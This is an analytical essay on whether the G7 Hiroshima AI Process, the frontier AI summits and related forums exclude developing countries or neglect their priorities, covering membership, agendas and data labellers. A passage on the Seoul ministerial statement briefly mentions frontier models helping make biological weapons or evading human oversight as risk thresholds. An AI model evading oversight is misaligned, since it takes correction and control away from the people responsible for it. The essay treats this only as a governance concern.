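# Global South criticism of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the frontier AI summits

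## The forums and which countries belong to them

Since 2023, governments have held much of their discussion of advanced artificial intelligence in forums that a few rich countries founded or hosted. The two most important are the Hiroshima AI Process of the Group of Seven (G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England. Commentators and civil-society groups in Africa and India object that these forums leave out most countries and give too little attention to what developing countries need from AI.

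The complaint about attendance surfaced within days of the Bletchley summit. In ESG Investor's *Inclusivity Key to Minimising AI's Social Harms*, Tess Buckley doubted that the participants could understand the damage AI does when "no one who's actually being harmed is in the room". Buckley is an AI ethics analyst at EthicsAnswer, an AI-powered platform for environmental, social and governance disclosure. It is easy to check who attended, but two terms need defining before counting the participants.

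"Global South" is a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", because most people live in these countries. Nobody keeps an official list, so counts of Global South members depend on which countries are included. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates appear repeatedly in the forums described below, and the Global South looks much better represented if they are counted than if the term is reserved for poorer countries. China raises a similar difficulty. Counts by continent are less open to dispute.

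A "club forum" is one whose founders or host choose who belongs. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to decide who attends an AI summit: the host picks the guests, countries qualify under criteria fixed beforehand, a core group attends alongside the host's guests, or every country may come. In all but the last, those already inside decide who else can join. Nobody makes that choice at the United Nations, where all 193 member states had a seat when the Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met, in Geneva in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), this was the first international AI forum to bring all of them together with companies and civil society. A club forum can still be large, and the G7's has grown a good deal.

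### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October, the leaders endorsed two texts for organisations that develop advanced AI: a set of International Guiding Principles and a more detailed International Code of Conduct. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, lists the Code's eleven actions. Developers are to identify risks, watch for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly, share information with one another, adopt governance and risk management policies, and secure their systems. They are also to make the origin of AI-generated content traceable, invest in safety research, apply AI to global challenges, support technical standards and safeguard the data they feed into their models.

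All of this is voluntary. The leaders called on companies to commit to the Code, but ignoring it breaks no law.

In the statement that accompanied the Principles and the Code, the G7 leaders (2023) told their ministers to consult governments, academics, civil society and businesses outside the group, "including developing and emerging economies". They also promised to keep the documents up to date through "ongoing inclusive multistakeholder consultations". Both documents were already finished, so the leaders were offering outside governments a part in later work and in revisions.

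The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, was given the job of checking whether companies follow the Code. In February 2025 it opened a reporting framework in which organisations answer 39 questions, in seven sections, about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first round. Only organisations based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an older intergovernmental body, now joined to the OECD's AI work), or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI could take part.

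By late November 2025 the OECD had received 24 reports. In the tally by Bogen and colleagues, Japanese organisations had sent nine of them and American organisations seven. Germany and Canada accounted for two apiece, and South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark for a single report apiece. None came from Africa, Latin America or India. This may partly be because few companies outside a handful of countries build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But organisations didn't need a frontier model to take part, since those that reported included telecommunications operators, three businesses with fewer than ten employees and a South Korean preparatory school. Distance from the G7 and its institutions probably also contributed.

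The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, with a simpler form meant to attract small and medium-sized firms. Model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI now each focus on the questions relevant to them, and the new version also covers AI agents. More than fifty organisations pledged to report, including the Indian technology company Infosys, but a large share of them are French. Organisations that have pledged may not yet have submitted a report. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* (2026) gives 1 September 2026 as the deadline for submissions to its next review.

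### The Friends Group

Countries outside the G7 can associate themselves with the Hiroshima AI Process through its Friends Group, which Japan announced in Paris on 2 May 2024. A government joins by declaring its support for the spirit of the process. Joining creates no binding duties and gives no seat in the G7, which produces the main texts. The group began with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

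By October 2025 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group had 57 countries and the European Union as members. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists them all in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). Thirty-one of the 57 countries are European, five are Latin American (Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) and three are African (Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria). The list includes India but not Brazil, China, South Africa or any small island state of the Caribbean or the Pacific.

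The order in which countries joined makes the G7's outreach look better. Nine governments joined between the launch and October 2025, and all but Israel are African or Southeast Asian. Notices from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications show that Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined during 2024. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025. However, the original 49 members included no African country.

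The group had 66 members by its second in-person meeting, held in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Only 34 of them attended, including Japan, and Brazil sent an observer, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Nine countries took part at ministerial level. Five of these were developing countries (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Peru), but none of the nine was African.

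The meeting produced an action plan, which is also voluntary. In it the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) promised extensive capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. The World Bank and Japan are to run AI Academy courses for members, Japan's aid agency plans to expand an online training programme for the Global South, and Egypt's communications ministry is to help lead seminars on AI governance. American companies and associations account for nine of the twenty entries in the plan's annex, and several of those describe work already under way. During the same week Japan hosted AI officials from seven Global South countries, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). Six of the seven countries were Southeast Asian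 and the other was Brazil, so Japan's outreach has gone mostly to its own region.

It is harder to tell how much the G7's leaders still care about the process. They met at Évian, in France, in June 2026, less than three weeks after the launch of version 2.0, with India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as guests. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. One omission is weak evidence that the leaders have lost interest, and they had relied on the process in their AI statement only a year before. Still, four of the five guests belonged to the Friends Group, so the summit was an especially good opportunity for the leaders to show that the group mattered to them.

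### The summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

The AI summits have no charter or permanent members. Each host decides whom to invite, and some or all of the governments present endorse a text at the end. The series began at Bletchley Park and moved to Seoul, Paris and then New Delhi, where India hosted it in February 2026.

| Text | Signatories | African states among them | India | China | US and UK |
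|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | Yes | Yes | No |

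Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the first summit on the safety of frontier AI, which about 150 representatives attended. There were three African delegations. Brazil and Chile attended from South America, and ESG Investor noted that Central America had no delegates. The Asian countries present included China, India, Indonesia and the Philippines.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating governments welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, and resolved to extend their cooperation on frontier risks to "further countries". Only New Zealand has been added to the declaration's list of countries since, in October 2024.

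The Seoul summit had two tiers. On the first day, heads of government and other leaders met and issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), signed by all the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. No African, Latin American or South Asian country signed, although the leaders recognized that AI would affect all states and promised to include a wide range of participants in discussions of its governance. They also backed the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and acknowledged the Friends Group, which was then less than three weeks old.

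Ministers met the next day, and the group grew to 27 countries and the EU. The seventeen added countries included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Chile and Mexico. China took part in the discussions but is not among the signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers' list leaves out Brazil, China and Ireland, which were on the Bletchley list, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. The African countries are the same three on both lists.

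Both the leaders' and the ministers' texts had substance. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which three African governments signed, contains the most specific safety commitment governments made in Seoul. The ministers, not the leaders, agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a frontier model would pose severe risks, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading human oversight. The ministers also committed themselves to capacity-building and recognised a need for joint research with developing countries. Only the leaders adopted an annex on cooperation in safety science, which led to a standing network.

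The Paris summit of February 2025 drew participants from more than 100 countries. Its statement had the broadest support of the summit texts, with about twice as many signatories as Bletchley's, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series, declined to sign, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) and later British accounts record.

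### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Institutes and similar offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to work together on these tasks. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists the European Commission and nine countries as members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC, noted with some pride in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* that Kenya was the only African founder.

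Kenya's membership of the network was not assured. The network's founding document was the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration, which Kenya had not signed. Germany and Italy had signed it, and both looked like potential members. But CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that in September 2024 two members of the US cabinet, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would take the last place for the time being. The people running such a forum can therefore choose an African country over two G7 members when they want to. Still, Kenya's seat depended on a decision made in Washington, and no other African government had a right to one.

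After a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* sets out the change. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members as at the launch. Kenya is still the only African member, and neither India nor any Latin American country belongs.

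## Whether leaving out most countries is unfair or unwise

### The UN count

The main evidence about exclusion is a count in the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The Advisory Body was a group of experts serving in a personal capacity. It took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and recorded which of the 193 UN member states were party to each:

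- the OECD's AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, or GPAI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

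Only the seven G7 members were party to all of these. Another 44 countries were party to only one or two, and 118 were party to none. Nearly all of the 118 are in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
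| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

We can learn very little from the seven countries at the top, because only G7 members could be party to the G7 statement. No other country could have scored seven, and a country outside both the G7 and the G20 could score five at most. The figure of 118 depends less on the choice of texts. Dropping the G7 statement would leave it unchanged, because every G7 member is party to at least one other text in the sample, and dropping any other text could not lower it.

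Counting more texts could lower the figure of 118 a great deal. The Advisory Body left out two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI and the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. UNESCO has 194 member states, so including its Recommendation would have brought the figure close to zero. The Advisory Body discloses the omission, which makes sense in a count of forums outside the UN. But it was also recommending new UN institutions, and the figure is easy to misread when quoted without the footnote. Even Chesterman (2026), who was the Advisory Body's principal researcher, calls the sample "the seven most important such initiatives" in *Architecture Without an Architect*, while the body's report describes them only as "prominent".

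The count also omits regional agreements. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came out of a summit Rwanda hosted in April 2025. African governments have been making commitments about AI, but mostly outside the forums in the sample.

The sample also stops in May 2024. Since then, 58 countries have signed the Paris statement, and 91 countries and organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact by 24 February 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026). Including these texts would reduce the number of countries counted as having signed nothing.

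### A signature, a seat and a say

A more serious weakness of the Advisory Body's count is that it equates being party to a text with having influence. A government can endorse a text, take part in the meetings where governments discuss it, or put subjects on the agenda and change a draft before others have settled it.

Countries often have a seat at the talks, a signature on the text or influence over AI without having all three. Membership of the HAIP Friends Group is something like a signature, since members support a process whose main texts the G7 writes. China had a seat when ministers met in Seoul but did not sign their statement. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, but Okolo and Raji found that none of them had signed it by July 2025. The United States refused to sign in Paris but still has influence over AI.

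Okolo and Raji think the Global Majority should have a say in AI governance efforts and a significant role in starting them. In their view, inclusion should not mean inviting countries to the sidelines of a meeting or asking them to sign an agreement that others have drafted.

By this standard, more African countries were left out than the figure of 48 out of 54 implies. Judging by the membership lists, the six exceptions appear to be Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which signed at Bletchley; South Africa, which belongs to the G20; Senegal, which belonged to GPAI; and Egypt, which adheres to the OECD's principles. Only South Africa and Senegal were members of the body that issued the relevant text. Britain invited Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda to Bletchley, and Egypt adhered to principles that the OECD had already written.

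Several of the clubs are open to newcomers, as their defenders can point out. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence acknowledges that the OECD principles, the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's convention all admit supporters from outside the founding group, but it doubts that this will bring representation and legitimacy quickly or widely enough. The clubs also offer newcomers little more than the chance to sign.

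Even a full say in these processes would have limited value. Chesterman argues that a small number of private companies make many of the important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast, with which safeguards, and when to release it. Helping to write the Hiroshima Code gave Italy and Canada no power to make an American company follow it, and it would have given Kenya none. Exclusion therefore does less harm than the critics sometimes suggest, but that does not make it fairer.

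### The case for small forums

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published Sumaya Nur Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (2023) shortly before the Bletchley summit. Adan sets out three arguments for keeping forums small, which may explain why rich governments prefer to talk mostly among themselves, and then disputes them.

One is speed, because each additional party brings its own interests, and a large and varied group may take much longer to agree or never agree. Velasco and colleagues accept this too. They expect a summit with universal membership to carry more weight internationally but to lose focus and repeat the difficulties of other large institutions.

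The summits give mixed evidence about the effect of group size. In Seoul, the larger group of ministers made a more specific safety commitment than the smaller group of leaders. In Paris, the number of signatories doubled, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Neither case isolates the effect of size, because ministers and leaders do different work and the Paris summit had a much broader agenda.

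Another argument is that few countries build frontier AI, so an agreement among them could remove much of the global risk. The facts still support the premise. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. But this is a poor defence of the G7, because a forum chosen on these grounds would have to include China, and there would be little reason to include Italy.

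Finally, rules made by a few countries can spread. Adan's examples are the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which many countries have copied or drawn on, and the global minimum tax, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries. Both are successes, but the Hiroshima Code has little in common with the GDPR, which is binding law that foreign companies must obey to serve customers in Europe. Okolo and Raji also cite critics who think the GDPR's spread has been bad for poorer countries, because its rules assume different social norms, a different economy and regulators with more capacity to enforce them. For these critics, the spread of rules made by a few countries is a reason to let more countries help write them.

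Velasco and colleagues propose dividing the summits into two tracks to get the benefits of both small and large meetings. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and admit countries that meet set criteria, such as AI capabilities, expert talent or a regulatory framework. Track 2 would bring together a wider range of countries to discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

Their suggested list for Track 1 has fifteen countries and the EU. It includes China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no country from Africa or Latin America. Leading AI companies would attend, possibly as observers. Track 1 would set its own agenda, choose each summit's host from its own members and supply the committee that runs the series. It would also issue most of the political declarations.

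So under the proposal, most of the Global South would take part in one half of the summit but have no say over the other. The memo defends this by arguing that poorer countries already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. It also urges the summits to address the Global South's needs. It lists geographical diversity as a consideration in choosing members, but its suggested criteria for Track 1 do not include diversity. Adan is one of the memo's 30 authors, not all of whom endorse every recommendation.

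### Adan's replies

Adan gives five reasons to include the Global South, and only the fifth is about fairness. The first four are about effectiveness, and Adan uses them to try to convince rich governments that exclusion will defeat their own purposes.

Adan begins by arguing that many more countries will probably have the AI capabilities that only a few have now, because development is getting cheaper, knowledge is spreading and tools are appearing online. For some dangers, one country's failure would be enough to cause harm. Her example is a country that fails to prevent the publication of biological design tools that help people make weapons. Such tools need relatively little computing power, so many countries may already have the resources to build them.

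Events since 2023 mostly support her. In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* described Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a match for the best American ones. But the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence notes that while the cost of any given AI system falls over time, the cost of the most advanced systems, arguably the ones that most need controlling, rises. Diffusion is therefore a strong reason to include many countries in rules about the use and publication of existing technology. It is a weaker reason to include them from the start in rules about training the next frontier model, because only a few countries could break those rules.

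Her second reason is that excluding countries early reduces their support later. Governments that helped from the beginning are more likely to stay committed, and early texts can lock in a framing that countries joining later find hard to accept. If the first rules focus on stopping the spread of technology, for instance, developing countries may see them as a threat to their growth.

Adan offers two precedents, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). Major economies led both, and she writes that they "seemingly faltered" because exclusion bred mistrust among the countries left out. She is right to hedge, because rich participants decided both outcomes. The MAI talks collapsed in 1998 after France pulled out, and the European Parliament voted down ACTA in 2012. The two cases show that a small group can fail to agree or to win consent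 at home, but they are weak evidence that the anger of excluded countries makes agreements fail.

The third reason is that the United States and Britain could lose influence to competitors who pay more attention to the Global South. Adan, who gave this warning, pointed to China's infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, and to a new AI study group in the BRICS, the bloc of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. This argument concerns American and British interests in particular, and a Kenyan official might welcome the competition.

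Adan's fourth reason is expertise. Global South countries have specialists in policy and technology, workers who collect and label the data for AI systems, and experience of problems that rich countries meet less often. She is surely right that a forum without this knowledge will miss things, but its members can get the knowledge without admitting more countries. The UN's scientific panel, for example, draws 40 experts from all five UN regions. The argument supports consulting more people, but it isn't enough to show that their governments should be members.

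The remaining reason is ethical. AI products released in a few countries affect people everywhere, through misinformation, bias, lost jobs and unsafe systems, so the affected countries should help design the rules. Unlike the other four, this reason would still apply if ten governments made excellent rules that everyone later adopted. But it doesn't establish how much say each country should have, and giving a government a seat doesn't guarantee that its data labellers or the people harmed by an AI system will be heard.

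I think exclusion is easier to show to be unfair than unwise, at least in the short run.

The ethical reason against leaving countries out rests only on the premise that AI affects people in those countries, while the practical reasons depend on predictions about diffusion, support and rivalry. One of those predictions could be checked by 2026.

### China's rival organisation

In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier and hosts it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists ten African founders: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal,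 South Africa and Zambia. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia also signed.

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its main priority is capacity-building, and it says any state may join, so on paper it is not a club forum. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) puts WAICO's membership at 38 by mid-August. But it is still at an early stage. China's legislature approved the agreement only on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to approve it.

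Adan was right that a rival coalition would appear and attract the Global South, but it is much less clear that exclusion was the cause. In Africa, the countries with the least access to Western-led forums were less likely to join, the opposite of what we would expect if exclusion had driven membership. Three of the six African countries that seem to have been party to something in the UN count (Kenya, Senegal and South Africa) were founders of WAICO, compared with seven of the 48 that were party to nothing. Three more of the 48 (Sudan, Tanzania and Togo) joined soon afterwards, bringing that group's share to about a fifth.

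Governments active in AI diplomacy seem to join whatever initiatives are open to them, though the numbers are small. Kenya belongs to both the Western-led network of AI safety institutes and WAICO. According to Tanner and colleagues, Kazakhstan signed up in June 2026 to Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It signed up to WAICO in July.

The members' stated reasons do not settle the matter either. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry spoke of its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, and did not complain about other forums. Practical benefits may have mattered more. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China promised developing countries 5,000 training places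 over five years. China also had its own ambitions, and it had been a guest at the Bletchley summit.

India stayed out of WAICO, although The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) notes that Brazil, Russia and South Africa had all joined. India's absence fits Adan's theory, since India had been at Bletchley and had hosted its own summit, but it fits India's long rivalry with China equally well. The theory also does not easily explain why Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya joined, since they had been at Bletchley too. Adan could answer that countries invited to Bletchley had little say there, but then inviting more countries would not have been enough to prevent a rival organization.

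Some Western observers, in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments and thought it had few African participants. They were wrong about African participation, since Africans made up a third of the founders, but their criticism about commitments is fair for now. It is also uncertain how much say the members will have, and SESEC leaves open whether they will shape WAICO's standards or simply adopt China's.

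### The UN's universal forum

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoids the problem of choosing members, because every state has a seat. It resembles a proposal by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which wanted governments, companies and civil society to meet twice a year to compare ways of governing AI, voluntarily share information about serious incidents and discuss the findings of a scientific panel. The General Assembly committed to a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and established it in resolution 79/325.

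The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. According to Tanner and colleagues, six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and the plenaries covered AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safety, and human rights and oversight. The consultations gave governments and others a chance to influence the session before it began, which few countries had at Bletchley. Several participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape global AI governance.

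Others at the same discussion found the session abstract, as defenders of small forums would have predicted. Two days is very little time for 193 states, and a dialogue is for exchanging views, not negotiating binding rules. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, took part only at working level. Chesterman recalls "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious institutions when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024.

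The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The scientific panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That session will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

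## Whether the agenda neglects developing countries' priorities

A government can have a seat at a meeting and still find that the meeting deals mostly with other countries' worries. This is the other main complaint about the Hiroshima process and the early summits. Critics seldom spell it out in full, but it amounts to an argument:

1. The forums concentrate on dangers from the most capable models.
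2. Developing countries have more pressing needs: computing power, data, internet access, AI that works in local languages, and fair treatment of the people and places that supply the industry.
3. What a forum puts on its agenda affects where governments send money and which rules they write.
4. So the forums push these needs aside.

The texts from 2023 largely support the claim that the agenda focused on dangers from the most capable models. Only one sentence in the ten paragraphs of the Bletchley Declaration is about developing countries. In it, the governments welcomed policies that could help those countries build AI capacity. The declaration also mentions the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in passing. The governments gave a paragraph to fairness, bias, privacy and similar matters, where AI already does harm, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". But both items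 on their agreed agenda for further work were about the safety of frontier models.

The Hiroshima texts also contain little that is specific to developing countries. One of the eleven principles in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is that developers should prioritise AI for the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education. The phrase "developing countries" never appears, nor does any mention of who has computing power or which languages a model works in. A company in California could follow the principle by building a malaria diagnosis tool that rural clinics in Malawi can't use because they lack the necessary internet connection.

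Some of this is to be expected, because Britain called a summit on AI safety and the G7 wrote guidance for companies, and neither is an obvious place to raise money for data centres. A narrow agenda does harm only if nobody else takes up the remaining subjects, or if it takes attention away from them.

### What the critics asked for

The best-known protest against the Bletchley agenda gives the argument less support than one might expect. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, all British, coordinated it. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American and European union federations, according to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*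 (2023). They called the summit a closed-door event overly focused on speculation about remote risks, and wanted the communities most exposed to AI's harms to have a "powerful say and equal seat at the table".

The full letter, which the TUC published, does not mention the Global South or developing countries. Its examples are people sacked by an algorithm, profiled for a loan by postcode, or subjected to biometric surveillance and predictive policing. These things happen in poor countries too, and one signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, had members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. But the signatories were asking for attention to present harms, which a summit could have given without doing anything for a country where most people are offline.

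Early Indian commentary on the Hiroshima process doesn't argue that the agenda neglects development either. In a 2023 article in The Hindu, Krishna Ravi Srinivas of the New Delhi think tank RIS mostly explained the process and asked whether the G7's members would agree with one another. The G7 leaders' suggested topics, which Srinivas quotes, included copyright and foreign information manipulation but not development. Srinivas did not object to the omission. Srinivas did anticipate that countries outside the G7 might launch their own process, as China later did.

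In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), made at the UN Dialogue in July 2026, the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It wanted countries to control how others mine their national data and to share in the benefits. It also asked for infrastructure finance, technology transfer, training, open-source AI, and rules that work together without being identical. Safety came up only in the last of its seven requests, which was for developing countries to help set AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods.

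African specialists have given specific evidence for the demand for local languages. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss a medical emergency. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane was working on 50.

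The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) shows what an agenda looks like when African governments write it. It sorts the risks of AI into four kinds:

- *Environmental risks* come from data centres' use of energy and of fresh water, which some regions already lack, and from electronic waste.
- *System-level risks* are bias and breaches of privacy.
- *Structural risks* are wider gaps between men and women, lost jobs, an "AI divide" between those with and without access, and the use of people's work without respect for intellectual property.
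- *Risks to African values* include disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

The African Union's AI strategy treats too little use of AI as a problem, as well as the harm AI can cause. The obstacles it lists include limited internet access, with only 40% of Africans online in 2023, though that was double the share in 2015. Researchers also lack powerful computers, skilled colleagues and data in African languages. The strategy's list of risks does not include engineered pathogens or models that escape human control.

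| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Hiroshima Guiding Principles | African Union's risks and obstacles | South Centre's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internet access | In passing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local languages | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Yes | In general terms | No | No |
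| Pay of data labellers | No | Indirectly | No | No |

### Whether agendas move money

There is much less evidence that a forum's agenda determines where money goes. Safety attracted funds early, but Britain committed its money before the Bletchley summit met. Shortly before the summit, according to Computer Weekly, Sunak said Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce to test AI models. By contrast, the South Centre was still asking in July 2026 for the creation of a "proposed" Global Fund on AI. Rich governments may prefer to pay for things that protect their own citizens, in which case a different agenda at Bletchley would have changed little.

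The UN Dialogue is a partial test, because capacity-building was on its agenda from the start. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that participants called for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions in developing countries. Such calls do not themselves provide funding. The G7 process has since taken up capacity-building through the HAIP Friends Group, so its early focus on advanced models did not permanently exclude the subject.

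### Kenya's data labellers

Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled data for OpenAI to help limit harmful output from its models. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyans doing this work earned less than two dollars an hour. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) puts the pay of Sama's Kenyan labellers at about $13 to $16 a day. Their work helped make a frontier model safer, so the Bletchley governments could have discussed these workers without widening their agenda.

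The Bletchley Declaration does not mention the workers who label training data, and it refers to employment only as a field in which people use AI. The last Hiroshima principle asks developers to look after the quality of their training data but does not protect the people who label it. The closest the G7 comes to protecting them is in the preamble, which says that companies should act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Those principles ask a company to address abuses by its business partners as well as its own, so one could argue indirectly that OpenAI should have looked into its contractor's pay and conditions, although both texts are voluntary.

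The African Union's list of risks does not cover the labellers either. It includes job losses from AI but not the badly paid jobs AI creates. Civil-society groups came closest to covering them. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) include strong labour protections and greater accountability for large technology companies. The Alliance and another coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, also called for accountability along the whole supply chain and an end to "AI extractivism". CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* describes their complaint that communities supplying labour, energy and natural resources get little influence or benefit.

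Kenya could act alone by raising the minimum wage for labelling and requiring more psychological support, as Abungu and colleagues recommend for countries with many labellers. But a contractor facing higher costs in Nairobi might move the work to another country, and Sama already employed people in Uganda and India. This risk is a good reason for an international rule on labelling, but none of the governments' texts contains one.

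### Catastrophic risk as a Global South concern

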